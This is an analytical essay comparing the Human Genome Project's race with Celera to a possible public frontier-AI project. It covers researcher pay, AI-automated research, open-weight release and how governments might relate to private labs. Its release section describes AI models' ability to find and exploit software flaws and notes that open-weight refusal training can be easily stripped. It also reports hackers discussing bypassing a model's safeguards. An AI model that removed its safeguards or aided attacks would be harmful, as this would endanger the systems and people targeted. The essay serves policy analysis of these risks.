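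One option agreement gives an idea of how much Celera stock options could be worth. In June 1999 Celera's parent, by then called PE Corporation, gave TIGR the right to buy 1,292,350 Celera shares at $12.84 each. Early the next year the shares closed at $225, according to Seachrist in BioWorld. At that price, TIGR's paper profit was about $274 million. An employee with 10,000 options on the same terms would have gained about $2.1 million, if those terms allowed a sale. Anyone who still held on when the share price later collapsed lost most of that gain.

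At the June 2000 press event for the two genome drafts, Venter pointed out the gap in salaries and the stock options that only his side had. Salon's *The great gene race* (2000) reports that Collins then had a colleague tell the audience that the public database received 500,000 hits a day.

### Production work and scarce expertise

Sequencing a genome took both production work and scarce expertise. Managers could divide the production work, such as preparing DNA samples and running the machines, into steps and teach it to new staff. Other problems, such as writing software to assemble millions of fragments, required scarce expertise because few people anywhere knew how to approach them.

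Most of the workers the public project needed were production staff, and it could hire them locally. The Sanger Centre grew from 15 staff to 80 in its first year at its new site. Sulston advertised in the Cambridge Evening News and hired school leavers and a philosophy graduate, because he valued practical competence over qualifications. He came to think that some turnover was healthy. Bad management was a more pressing problem than turnover. When a consultant surveyed about a hundred staff, many had a low opinion of their managers, so the centre trained the managers and created a career ladder.

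Each side's method affected how much scarce expertise it needed. Myers compares each of the consortium's mapped pieces of DNA to a 1,500-piece jigsaw, and Celera's whole genome to one 50-million-piece jigsaw. Celera therefore depended on Myers's team more than the consortium, for most of the project, depended on any single group of programmers.

By spring 2000, the consortium had to combine unfinished sequence from more than 20 sources. UCSC Currents reported that Lander had asked David Haussler, a computer scientist at Santa Cruz, to help analyse the genome. Haussler's collaborator Jim Kent, a 41-year-old doctoral student who had worked in computer animation, offered to write the assembly program. *Some Assembly Required* (Smith and Weber Morales, 2001) describes him working four 80-hour weeks in his garage and icing his wrists. He ran the finished program on 22 June, three days before Celera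 completed its assembly, according to UC Santa Cruz (2015).

Kent was partly motivated by the fear that companies would use patents to restrict access to the genome. The consortium didn't have to recruit him away from Celera or match its pay, and open data made it easy for an outsider to help. The consortium was also very lucky. So few people could do such work that Haussler and Myers had belonged to the same weekly discussion group in Colorado some 20 years earlier. A public project can make it easy for someone like Kent to help, but it can't plan on getting that help.

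### Which kind a frontier model needs

Building a frontier model also takes production work, such as cleaning data, running computers and checking answers. But it depends more on scarce expertise than the public genome did. Someone has to choose the model's size, the mix of training data and the settings for a run that may cost $1 billion, and nobody can try every combination at full scale.

A headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring market, estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first long training run. Headhunters profit from the impression that talent is scarce, so the figure is best taken as a rough guide. The report says that companies hire these people largely for what they have learned from failed experiments elsewhere. Researchers call this knowledge a recipe.

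Some evidence also suggests a surplus of AI talent. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who says that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. In 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵* (2026), Wei Xiaokang, who used to lead recruitment at ByteDance, says that top-100 specialists in foundation models now outnumber the jobs for them, and that some graduates with good papers and internships can't get interviews. He thinks only people who can open up new directions are still scarce.

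If that became true elsewhere, a public project could hire many capable builders at moderate pay and use published recipes to make a good model some months behind the frontier. Overtaking the private laboratories would probably require the few people everyone still wants to hire.

### What private laboratories and governments pay

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff of about 4,000 received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025. Anthropic's staff cost over $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026).

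Public pay is far lower even where governments have relaxed the rules. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised jobs paying up to £145,000 a year. Of that, £68,770 was ordinary civil service salary and the rest was a special allowance for technical staff. The main American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year. Contractors run almost all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, so most of the scientists there aren't on that scale.

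| Staff | Pay per person per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, average, 2025 | $1.5 million | Stock only |
| Anthropic, average, 2026 | Over $1.2 million | Cost to the company |
| Elite specialists in China, 2026 | Up to about $2.8 million | Whole package |
| Ordinary AI researchers at large Chinese companies | About $280,000–420,000 | Whole package |
| AI Security Institute, top grade, 2025 | About $190,000 | Salary and allowance |
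| US federal scale, maximum, 2025 | $195,200 | Salary |

A few offers are much larger. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making big offers, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received such a bonus.

A large public project could afford to match average private pay. Paying 200 researchers $1.5 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than a third of the likely cost of one frontier training run. Wei similarly says that 100 million yuan a year, or about $14 million, isn't expensive for a private company to pay a top researcher. If that person made a $1 billion run 2% more efficient, the company would save $20 million.

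The politics would be harder, because a British minister would have to defend paying each of 200 people more than six times the prime minister's salary. A smaller project would also run short of money. The European Future AI Lab would spend about a quarter of its initial funding in the first year on paying 200 people at that rate.

High pay doesn't reliably keep people, either. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures cited by 宁. Andrew Tulloch turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion, joined a few months later on undisclosed terms, and was leaving again by September 2026, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

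The median researcher at Anthropic has reportedly been there for only 0.8 years, but this is weak evidence of how many people leave. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so at least 60% of them must have joined during that year.

### What a public project can offer instead

People were leaving universities for AI companies well before pay reached these levels. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that students at universities that lost AI professors later created fewer AI start-ups. A public project that hired professors full-time could do similar damage, so it would do better to let them keep teaching.

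Neither study shows that pay alone caused the moves, because companies also had more compute. A public project can offer some compute too. Many of the lead contributors to Apertus were doctoral students, and their training run used up to 4,096 of Alps's chips, far more than most university researchers will ever get. That much compute is a strong attraction for someone at a university, but it would be a step down for someone at OpenAI.

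Publication also helps public projects hire and keep scientists, because it gives them credit for their work. The first OLMo paper credits 43 people for work that a private laboratory might have kept secret. But recruiters can also use those credits to find people to hire. In 2022 more than 1,000 volunteer researchers contributed to BLOOM, a large open model trained on a French public supercomputer. The company Hugging Face led the effort. Two of BLOOM's main contributors, Teven Le Scao and Lucile Saulnier, later joined the French company Mistral.

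Some people accept much lower pay for work with a purpose they believe in. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, private laboratories also attract people with a mission. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has warned his staff that more and more people are joining for the money instead of the mission, which suggests that the mission used to attract a larger share of recruits. It also lists several academics who have joined the company, including the Berkeley computer scientist Jelani Nelson. Myers also said that he went to Celera for the science, with an assurance that he could publish.

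Location kept some people on the public side in the 1990s. Jane Rogers, who became the Sanger Centre's head of sequencing, came there because she had a young son in Cambridge and disliked commuting to London. Sulston decided against moving the centre to Edinburgh, partly because some staff wouldn't have followed. Switzerland has less of this advantage in AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Zurich.

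These examples show that a public project can assemble a competent team, though mostly from people who were already in universities or nonprofits. They don't show that it could hire 200 researchers from the leading laboratories. To recruit them, it might do better to offer two- or three-year terms, with a right to return like the one Myers had. Some researchers who wouldn't accept lower pay for a whole career might accept it for two years.

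An open project also loses less when someone leaves. When a researcher leaves a private team for a competitor, the team can lose its record of the failed experiments that person ran. A project that publishes its logs, as Marin does, keeps that record, and the next person it hires can read it.

### When AI does more of the research

Private laboratories increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in its filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though this estimate relies on ratings from its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company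 will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

If the automation of AI research continues, a public project may need fewer researchers, and the pay gap may matter less. But it would need more compute to run the AI researchers and their experiments, and compute is much harder for it to afford than staff. The proposed CERN for AI could pay 300 people OpenAI's average pay for about 4% of its yearly budget, but the whole budget is about a tenth of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute. Automation would therefore probably worsen the project's position.

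The remaining researchers could also become more expensive. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line. One person's judgement, good or bad, can then affect far more work than before. Wei expects AI to widen the gap in economic value between the best people and everyone else.

A public project would also need a model to do this research. If it rented one from Anthropic or OpenAI, it would depend on a competitor more heavily than the genome centres depended on Perkin-Elmer. A sequencing machine kept working after delivery, whatever its maker wanted, but an AI company can raise the price of its model, withdraw access at any time, or enforce its ban on using the model to build competing ones.

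The project could instead run an open model on its own computers, so it also wouldn't have to send its plans to a rival. But open models lag behind private ones, and that lag would slow the research. Suppose the best models double a team's research output every six months and open models trail them by six months. A team using open models would then get half as much done as a private team of the same size for as long as the lag lasted.

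A project could rent the stronger model for routine coding, if it could get a contract that allowed this, and keep an open model ready to take over. It would have to test the open model regularly on real work.

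## Open release when the product can cause serious harm

An open project that built a frontier model would give it to criminals and hostile governments as well as to hospitals. The Human Genome Project never faced this problem in a serious form. A public AI project may have to choose between spreading a dangerous ability and keeping its model closed, as private laboratories do.

### Two kinds of harm

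A technology is dual use if it serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a thief break in. Data can also harm the people they describe. If someone leaks a patient's medical records, the patient may suffer even though nobody could use the records as a weapon.

The two kinds of harm need different remedies. Employers and insurers are best placed to misuse someone's medical records, and a government can identify, regulate and fine them. To prevent the misuse of a tool, it has to stop strangers, some of them abroad, who may already be breaking the law.

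Public debate about the human sequence focused mostly on harm to the people it described. Coral recalls in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people feared employers and health insurers would use genetic information to discriminate against them. The other big argument, over patents, was about who would own the results.

The American agencies set up a programme in 1990 to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications. It funded public education and research on privacy, genetic testing and fair treatment. Goodson puts the programme's share of the NIH's genome budget at about 5%. At 3% to 5% of total American spending, it would have cost roughly $80 million to $185 million over the life of the project. Concern about privacy also changed how the project collected DNA. A laboratory in Buffalo, New York, which recruited volunteers through a newspaper advertisement, took samples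 from more people than it needed and removed the names.

Goodson is too generous in saying that the programme resolved all the important issues "without drama". A 1996 law stopped group health plans from refusing people cover because of their genes, but Congress didn't pass a full ban on genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008. That was 13 years after members first proposed one and five years after the project ended. The ban still doesn't cover life insurance. The delay probably did limited damage, because few people had genetic tests in those years.

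### Why the reference sequence was safe to publish

The reference sequence is a composite of several people's DNA, and in 2001 nobody knew what most of it did. Anyone who wanted to use it to hurt people would have needed a laboratory and much more knowledge.

In 1999 the British Medical Association warned that genetic knowledge might one day make it possible to build weapons that target particular ethnic groups. The genome gave this fear little support, since any two people share about 99.9% of their sequence and most of the remaining variation occurs within populations, not between them.

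The genomes of viruses and bacteria were a harder case. Scientists published those too, and in 2002 American researchers showed that a laboratory could make live poliovirus from its published sequence. A committee of the US National Academies considered restrictions but in 2004 recommended keeping such genomes open, partly because people working on vaccines and treatments needed them.

### What genomics later restricted

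Genomics restricts access to some data. In the NIH's main database for studies that link genes to disease, anyone can read about a study, but a researcher who wants the participants' individual data must apply to a committee, state a purpose and promise not to identify anyone.

In 2008 researchers showed that someone who already had a person's DNA data could use even a study's summary figures to tell whether that person had taken part. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust took such figures off their open websites. Ten years later the NIH judged the risk low enough to reopen access to most of them. The agencies could tighten and loosen access because they controlled the databases, but they couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

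AI has reopened the question of whether pathogen data should be openly available. In early 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* that most biological data should stay open, with stricter controls on the small part most likely to give AI models dangerous capabilities. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, had already excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a genome model it published in 2025. Other researchers then recovered some of the missing ability by training the open weights further on viral data, so this kind of filtering works best if the data are also hard to get.

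A public AI project that held something back would therefore be departing from the Bermuda Principles, but not from how genomics works today.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The best evidence that frontier AI differs from the genome concerns hacking. To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software (a vulnerability) and then develop a way to use it (an exploit). Defenders also look for vulnerabilities so they can fix them first.

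On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

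Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure how well models develop exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that earlier AI tools had already searched.

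The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them helps explain some conflicting reports about open models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws. GLM-5.2 did less well when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier, though it cost about $46 a run, against $85 for the Claude model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't measure how either model would do against a well-protected company.

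An open model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them should help defenders more than attackers, because attackers need both skills. The defenders' advantage shrinks as open models get better at exploiting flaws.

There is less evidence of actual misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards. Neither report shows how much more damage these models let hackers do.

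### How the US government stopped two models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. A few days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

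The government never published its order to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials described a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the only results Anthropic had seen were minor flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis.

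Two weeks later the government allowed a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 again. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were about 20. The Commerce Department dropped its controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). OpenAI set its public release for 9 July (Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026)).

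The government kept a say in who got the strongest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for the partners in their security programmes, although the White House called participation voluntary. In August the administration finished a wider framework for frontier models but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

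These events are weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, because the government lifted the controls within three weeks and never published its reasons. But they show that a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide in a few hours. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. No order to Z.ai could have removed the copies that people downloaded. The August framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

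### Why nobody can recall open weights

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs to check what users ask and what the model answers, and have staff watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. When someone finds a way round these safeguards, the company can fix the problem for every user at once.

Of a model's safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the weights. The company runs the others on its own machines, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. AISI notes that these users can often reverse the refusal training easily. In its tests of recent open models, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

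A developer can take a model's weights off its website, but people who have copies can keep and share them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also says that developers lose control of a model once they release it, though it credits open weights with more innovation and competition. The consortium couldn't have recalled the human sequence either, but it never had a reason to.

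### The dilemma for a public project

Put together, these points make a case against copying the Human Genome Project:

1. Some frontier models could do serious harm if anyone could use them without safeguards.
2. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone do that, permanently.
3. A public project that reaches the frontier and publishes its weights may therefore spread a dangerous ability.
4. The Human Genome Project's main justification for competing with Celera was that everyone could have its results.
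5. A public project that withholds its weights loses that justification.

The evidence for the first premise is currently strongest for hacking, and the premise applies only to models near the frontier. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM can publish everything with little risk, because stronger models are already freely available. But a public model has to be close to the frontier to limit what private laboratories can charge for their best work, so the projects that best fit the genome precedent are also the ones for which open release is risky.

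Europe's two most ambitious plans take opposite approaches to open release. The contest rules require EUROPA to publish its model weights. The Centre for Future Generations wants its CERN for AI to protect model weights from theft, and suggests tiers of membership so that countries could join later without getting access to sensitive technology. EUROPA's 2027 model may be weaker than the Chinese open models of the time, in which case publishing it would add little danger. If the project succeeds, though, its funders will have required it to publish the kind of model that the US government restricted in June.

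The last premise is the easiest to dispute, because openness to everyone isn't all that can make a project public. Tan and colleagues also want public bodies to govern the models, keep them running and ensure that people can use them. A project could do all of that without releasing the weights.

### The case for publishing anyway

Open models help people defend against cyberattacks. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models in 2026, safeguards kept it from using leading American models for the work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. A bank can run an open model on its own machines to search its code without sending it to another company. AISI also needs open weights for some of its AI safety research.

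Relying on closed models also has risks. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, defenders lost it too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that open weights let government agencies adapt a system without depending on one company's policies or finances.

Another argument is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one will soon be free. An article in Lawfare says that open models are already very useful for some kinds of attack and that "the genie is out of the bottle". Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, according to AISI's figures. Suppose a public project matches the frontier today and a Chinese company will publish an equally good model in six months. If the project publishes now, criminals get the model's hacking ability six months early. That still does harm,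 but much less than if nobody else would ever have published an equally good model.

Hospitals and small companies would get the same six months' head start. If the project waited three months, it would halve both the extra danger and its model's lead over other free models, so it can't remove the danger and keep the full lead.

The argument also creates a problem for advocates of public AI, who say a public project is necessary because companies could stop publishing their models at any time. That may well happen. Lawfare reported in July that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions after a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying American models. But if the Chinese companies did stop, people could no longer expect to get a similar model elsewhere soon, so the public project's release would be both most valuable and most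 dangerous then.

Goodson thinks the worry is exaggerated. In his 2023 talk, he called existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity, a "science fiction smokescreen" that large technology companies created to distract from the real issues. He agreed with the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter that people should focus on lost jobs. Coral takes safety more seriously, but she argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons encourages countries to hoard it.

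They may be right about the more extreme warnings. But Goodson was speaking two and a half years before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers without threatening humanity. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who blames Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington, said there was "some truth" in the warnings about the model's hacking ability.

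Sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring about closed models but less so about open ones, because OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-5.5 and block those who misused it.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open weights create special risks but wants the US to develop safer open-weight models, because otherwise the world will rely on Chinese ones. A public project would be a natural place to do this work. But nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that reliably survive a determined user's changes to the weights, and AISI says no current approach guarantees safety. Combining several partial measures might still reduce the risk.

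### Publishing later

In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. It acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the model after release.

A two-week delay isn't long enough to fix much software. By early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Somebody has to write, test and install a fix for each one. A delay that ends before people have installed the fixes mostly postpones attacks.

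A public project could set a condition for release instead of a date. It might publish its model's weights once independent testers found that an equally capable open model already existed, since its own release would then add little danger. By then its model would have no lead over other open models, though it could still be the only one with published training data and code. The condition might never be met if other developers stopped publishing their weights, so the project would need a fallback, such as a review every six months.

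Delaying a release also works only for dangers that people can reduce in the meantime. A company can fix flaws in its software before the release, but no similar fix will stop people from believing a convincing lie.

### Access for vetted users

A project can let some people use the model immediately instead of waiting. Anthropic started with about 50 organisations in April and added about 150 in June. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply. NIH committees have managed access to individuals' genomes in a similar way for years, so public bodies know how to do this.

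Celera's data were free to academics and its terms for them were mild, but Williams still found less research on the genes those terms covered. An application form for an AI model could also discourage people, especially those at small institutions without lawyers. A public project could avoid some of Celera's mistakes by letting users own and sell what they make with the model, and by explaining the rules clearly enough that a scientist knows whether she can share results with her students.

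Someone also has to decide who gets access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was choosing companies one by one, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A public project could publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses someone, and allow appeals to a body that doesn't run the project. This would make it more accountable than the US system was in 2026 or a company acting alone.

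In an international AI project, one government might be able to shut out the other members' citizens, as the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff. To prevent this, the members would have to agree beforehand on who can restrict access and keep the model on computers that no single government can order them to switch off. The genome consortium could avoid this problem because every laboratory could keep its own copy of the sequence.

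### Publishing everything except the weights

A project could keep its weights private and publish its tests, safety tools and some of its methods. Test results are the easiest to share, because they show which models are dangerous without giving anyone access to those models. Safety tools, such as programs that detect harmful requests, would help smaller developers that can't afford to build their own, though attackers could study them for weaknesses. Training methods need more care, because a cheaper way to train a powerful model helps anyone with enough chips, including any government that wants the model for attacks.

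Outsiders could still examine the model without downloading it. Tan and colleagues describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that lets scientists look inside large open models hosted on its machines and change how they work. A public project could offer vetted researchers similar access to a model whose weights it kept private, so they could study much more than the text that commercial services usually return.

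The public could use the model through a service that the project runs at cost. If the model was good enough, private laboratories would have to keep their prices close to the project's, even though nobody could download its weights. But the project would have to pay for every answer or charge for it, and users would again depend on a provider that could withdraw the model. Tan and colleagues make this complaint about private companies. The project could partly address it by promising to keep each version running for a fixed number of years unless an independent body found a serious danger.

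A public AI project could also publish its older weights once equally capable open models existed. A hospital would then use the newest model through the public service and get a copy some months later. Collins could promise Congress that everyone would have the data within a day, but on these terms the project could promise only that the public would set the rules for using its best model and could download it later.

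## Whether to compete with private laboratories, join them or check their work

A government that can't afford a frontier model, or doesn't dare publish one, can try to influence the companies that build them. The Human Genome Project's leaders faced a similar choice between 1998 and 2000, when they turned down an offer to divide the work with Celera and twice tried and failed to reach a formal agreement with the company. The rejected offer and failed talks are as relevant to a government deciding what to do about AI as the race itself, which advocates of public AI projects usually cite as a case for competing.

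### What competing did to the public side

By 1998 the consortium was loosely coordinating 16 major sequencing centres. According to a management study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Collins gave five of them 85% of the work and left the other 11 to share the rest. PhD students had done much of the sequencing and found it tedious, so the large centres hired technicians and worked in shifts. Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis had 200 people and ran its machines 19 hours a day.

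In February 1999 the five centres met in Houston and decided to produce a draft within little more than a year. Waterston was unconvinced, because the existing method had already finished about 15% of the sequence and he thought it could finish about half by the end of 2000. Sulston sided with Collins in favour of the draft, because publishing it would help biologists and block patents. He knew many of his own staff would have agreed with Waterston.

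The new deadline took the smaller partners by surprise. André Rosenthal, who had fought his own government over data release, had expected his institute in Jena to produce about 7% of the sequence. He complained to *Science* that the consortium no longer made policy in an international spirit. In May 1999 Collins apologised to the foreign groups. They could keep their claims to parts of certain chromosomes only if they kept pace. Sydney Brenner, who had started the nematode research that Sulston had worked on, said the managed project had become "a bit like Stalinist Russia".

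Celera was only one cause of these changes. Collins had discussed closer coordination with some of the centre directors in December 1997, five months before Venter's announcement, and Sulston and Waterston had proposed a draft as early as 1994–5. The threat from Celera gave Collins the authority to do what he was already considering.

The participants disagree about how much time the competition saved. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Waterston attributed the speed-up to better machines and Celera's announcement. Ari Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's part of the project, said in an interview published by NHGRI (2019) that Venter had given the public side a "swift kick in the pants". Patrinos had struggled to make his department's three genome laboratories concentrate on sequencing. When he took over, each was getting $10 million simply because the department had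 $30 million to divide among the three. He welcomed Celera as a way to pressure them.

Sulston told BBC News in June 2000 that Celera hadn't speeded things up very much. Neither man was neutral, since Patrinos later worked for Venter and Sulston had spent two years fighting him. The change in the official deadlines suggests that Patrinos was closer to the truth, although the new machines would have brought some of the improvement anyway.

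### Attempts to divide or share the work

At a press conference on 11 May 1998, Venter first suggested that the public project sequence the mouse genome. The Washington Times (2004) quotes him as saying, "So while we do the human genome, you can do mouse." When he repeated the idea to the public laboratories at Cold Spring Harbor, James Watson thought it was like asking them to walk into the sea and drown.

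Venter's proposal that the consortium sequence the mouse and leave the human genome to Celera was insulting but not absurd. The mouse was already on the public project's list, and biologists learn a lot about human genes by comparing them with those of mice. But Celera hadn't promised not to sequence the mouse itself, and it later did. If the consortium had accepted the offer, it might have lost both genomes to Celera.

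Gerald Rubin, who led the public fruit fly project, had a better experience. Under its *Memorandum of Understanding* with Celera Genomics, the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project would supply a map and sequences from both ends of 12,500 large DNA fragments. Celera would sequence the whole genome to tenfold coverage, then start putting the results in GenBank, depositing every sizeable piece by 1 January 2000.

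The document wasn't legally binding, and either side could leave with 30 days' notice. But under his federal grant, Rubin could use other people's sequence only after it was public, so Celera had to release its data if it wanted his group's help in finishing the genome. The company also wanted to prove that its method worked on an animal. Rubin still had to stay alert, and when a notice forbidding anyone to redistribute the fly data appeared on a government website, he had it removed within two days.

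Patrinos wanted an agreement with Celera on the human genome as well. He later described it as mostly symbolic, a way to calm a dispute that was becoming ugly. The IBM Center's study describes a more substantial agreement, in which Celera would have helped the Energy Department sequence its three assigned chromosomes. Collins was willing to consider a draft and edited it.

When Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust found out, the trust objected. According to the study, it contacted the British science minister, who spoke to President Clinton's science adviser, and in September 1999 Tony Blair became involved. Harold Varmus, the head of the NIH, berated the department's staff at a meeting that Patrinos did not attend. The department dropped the plan. The trust's independence had helped protect the public project from Congress, but it also let the trust block a compromise that some American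 officials wanted.

By late 1999 the public side as a whole was ready to negotiate. The Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble* reports that Varmus and others had concluded that Celera's methods were working too well to ignore. The public project had promised to release all its data within a day, but on 29 December its negotiators went to a meeting at Dulles airport prepared to give Celera exclusive commercial rights over the combined data for up to a year.

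Celera insisted that its rights last several years and also cover later improvements by public laboratories. It also wanted control of some products based on the data, such as chips that test thousands of genes at once. Academics would get the sequence through Celera's website. Tony White, the head of Celera's parent company, called the public side's offer "pretty meaningless". In the Sanger Institute's statement on the breakdown, *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), one of the public negotiators said Celera's terms seemed to amount to "an effective monopoly".

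The public side had little to bargain with, because Celera could already use all the public data and so lost almost nothing by leaving the talks. Rubin, by contrast, could offer help that Celera wanted, and his funder had set the terms in advance.

A much smaller agreement succeeded a few months later. Patrinos invited Collins and Venter to his house for pizza and beer, without their advisers, who he believed wanted to fight to the end. After four meetings, Collins and Venter agreed to announce their drafts together. They shared the credit without sharing their data, and the truce broke down that December over plans to publish jointly. In 2001 Celera also joined an Energy Department laboratory in a four-year project to build faster computers for biology, according to GCN's *Energy joins Celera on supercomputing project* (2001). That project was easier to arrange because no one had to settle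 who controlled the human genome.

### Four positions on AI

People who want governments to do more about frontier AI disagree on whether to compete with private laboratories, merge with them, inspect them or do the work they leave undone. Each position has a rough counterpart in the genome race.

| Position | What governments would do | Closest genome episode |
|---|---|---|
| Build a public rival | Pay for a laboratory that trains its own frontier models | The consortium's acceleration after May 1998 |
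| Merge frontier efforts | Combine companies' and countries' work in one secure project | The failed talks of December 1999 |
| Inspect and regulate | Leave development to companies and check what they do | Attempts to hold Celera to its promises on data |
| Supply what is missing | Pay for data, tests and safety research | Venter's suggestion about the mouse |

The Centre for Future Generations, which has proposed a European "CERN for AI", favours competing with private laboratories. A government with its own laboratory can fall back on it if a foreign company raises its prices or cuts off access. It also employs people who can judge what companies say about their models. Sulston's laboratory did the same kind of work as Celera, so he could explain why the company's claim to have covered 90% of the genome was misleading, although few journalists listened.

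The Human Genome Project's acceleration in 1998–2000 supports this position, but only for a public project that already has the staff, machines and money to respond to a private competitor. The CERN for AI would start without the staff or machines, and with far less money than OpenAI. If it fell a year behind, its main benefit would be training people to inspect private laboratories' work well, at a high cost.

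Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, uses the name "CERN for AI" for a different plan. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes that companies and countries gradually combine their frontier work in a single civilian project. They would first build chips and data centres that are very hard to break into, then pool their safety research and agree on rules for making models more capable. They would combine their computing power and technical secrets only after these steps, to build systems well beyond human ability and distribute them, or weaker versions, around the world.

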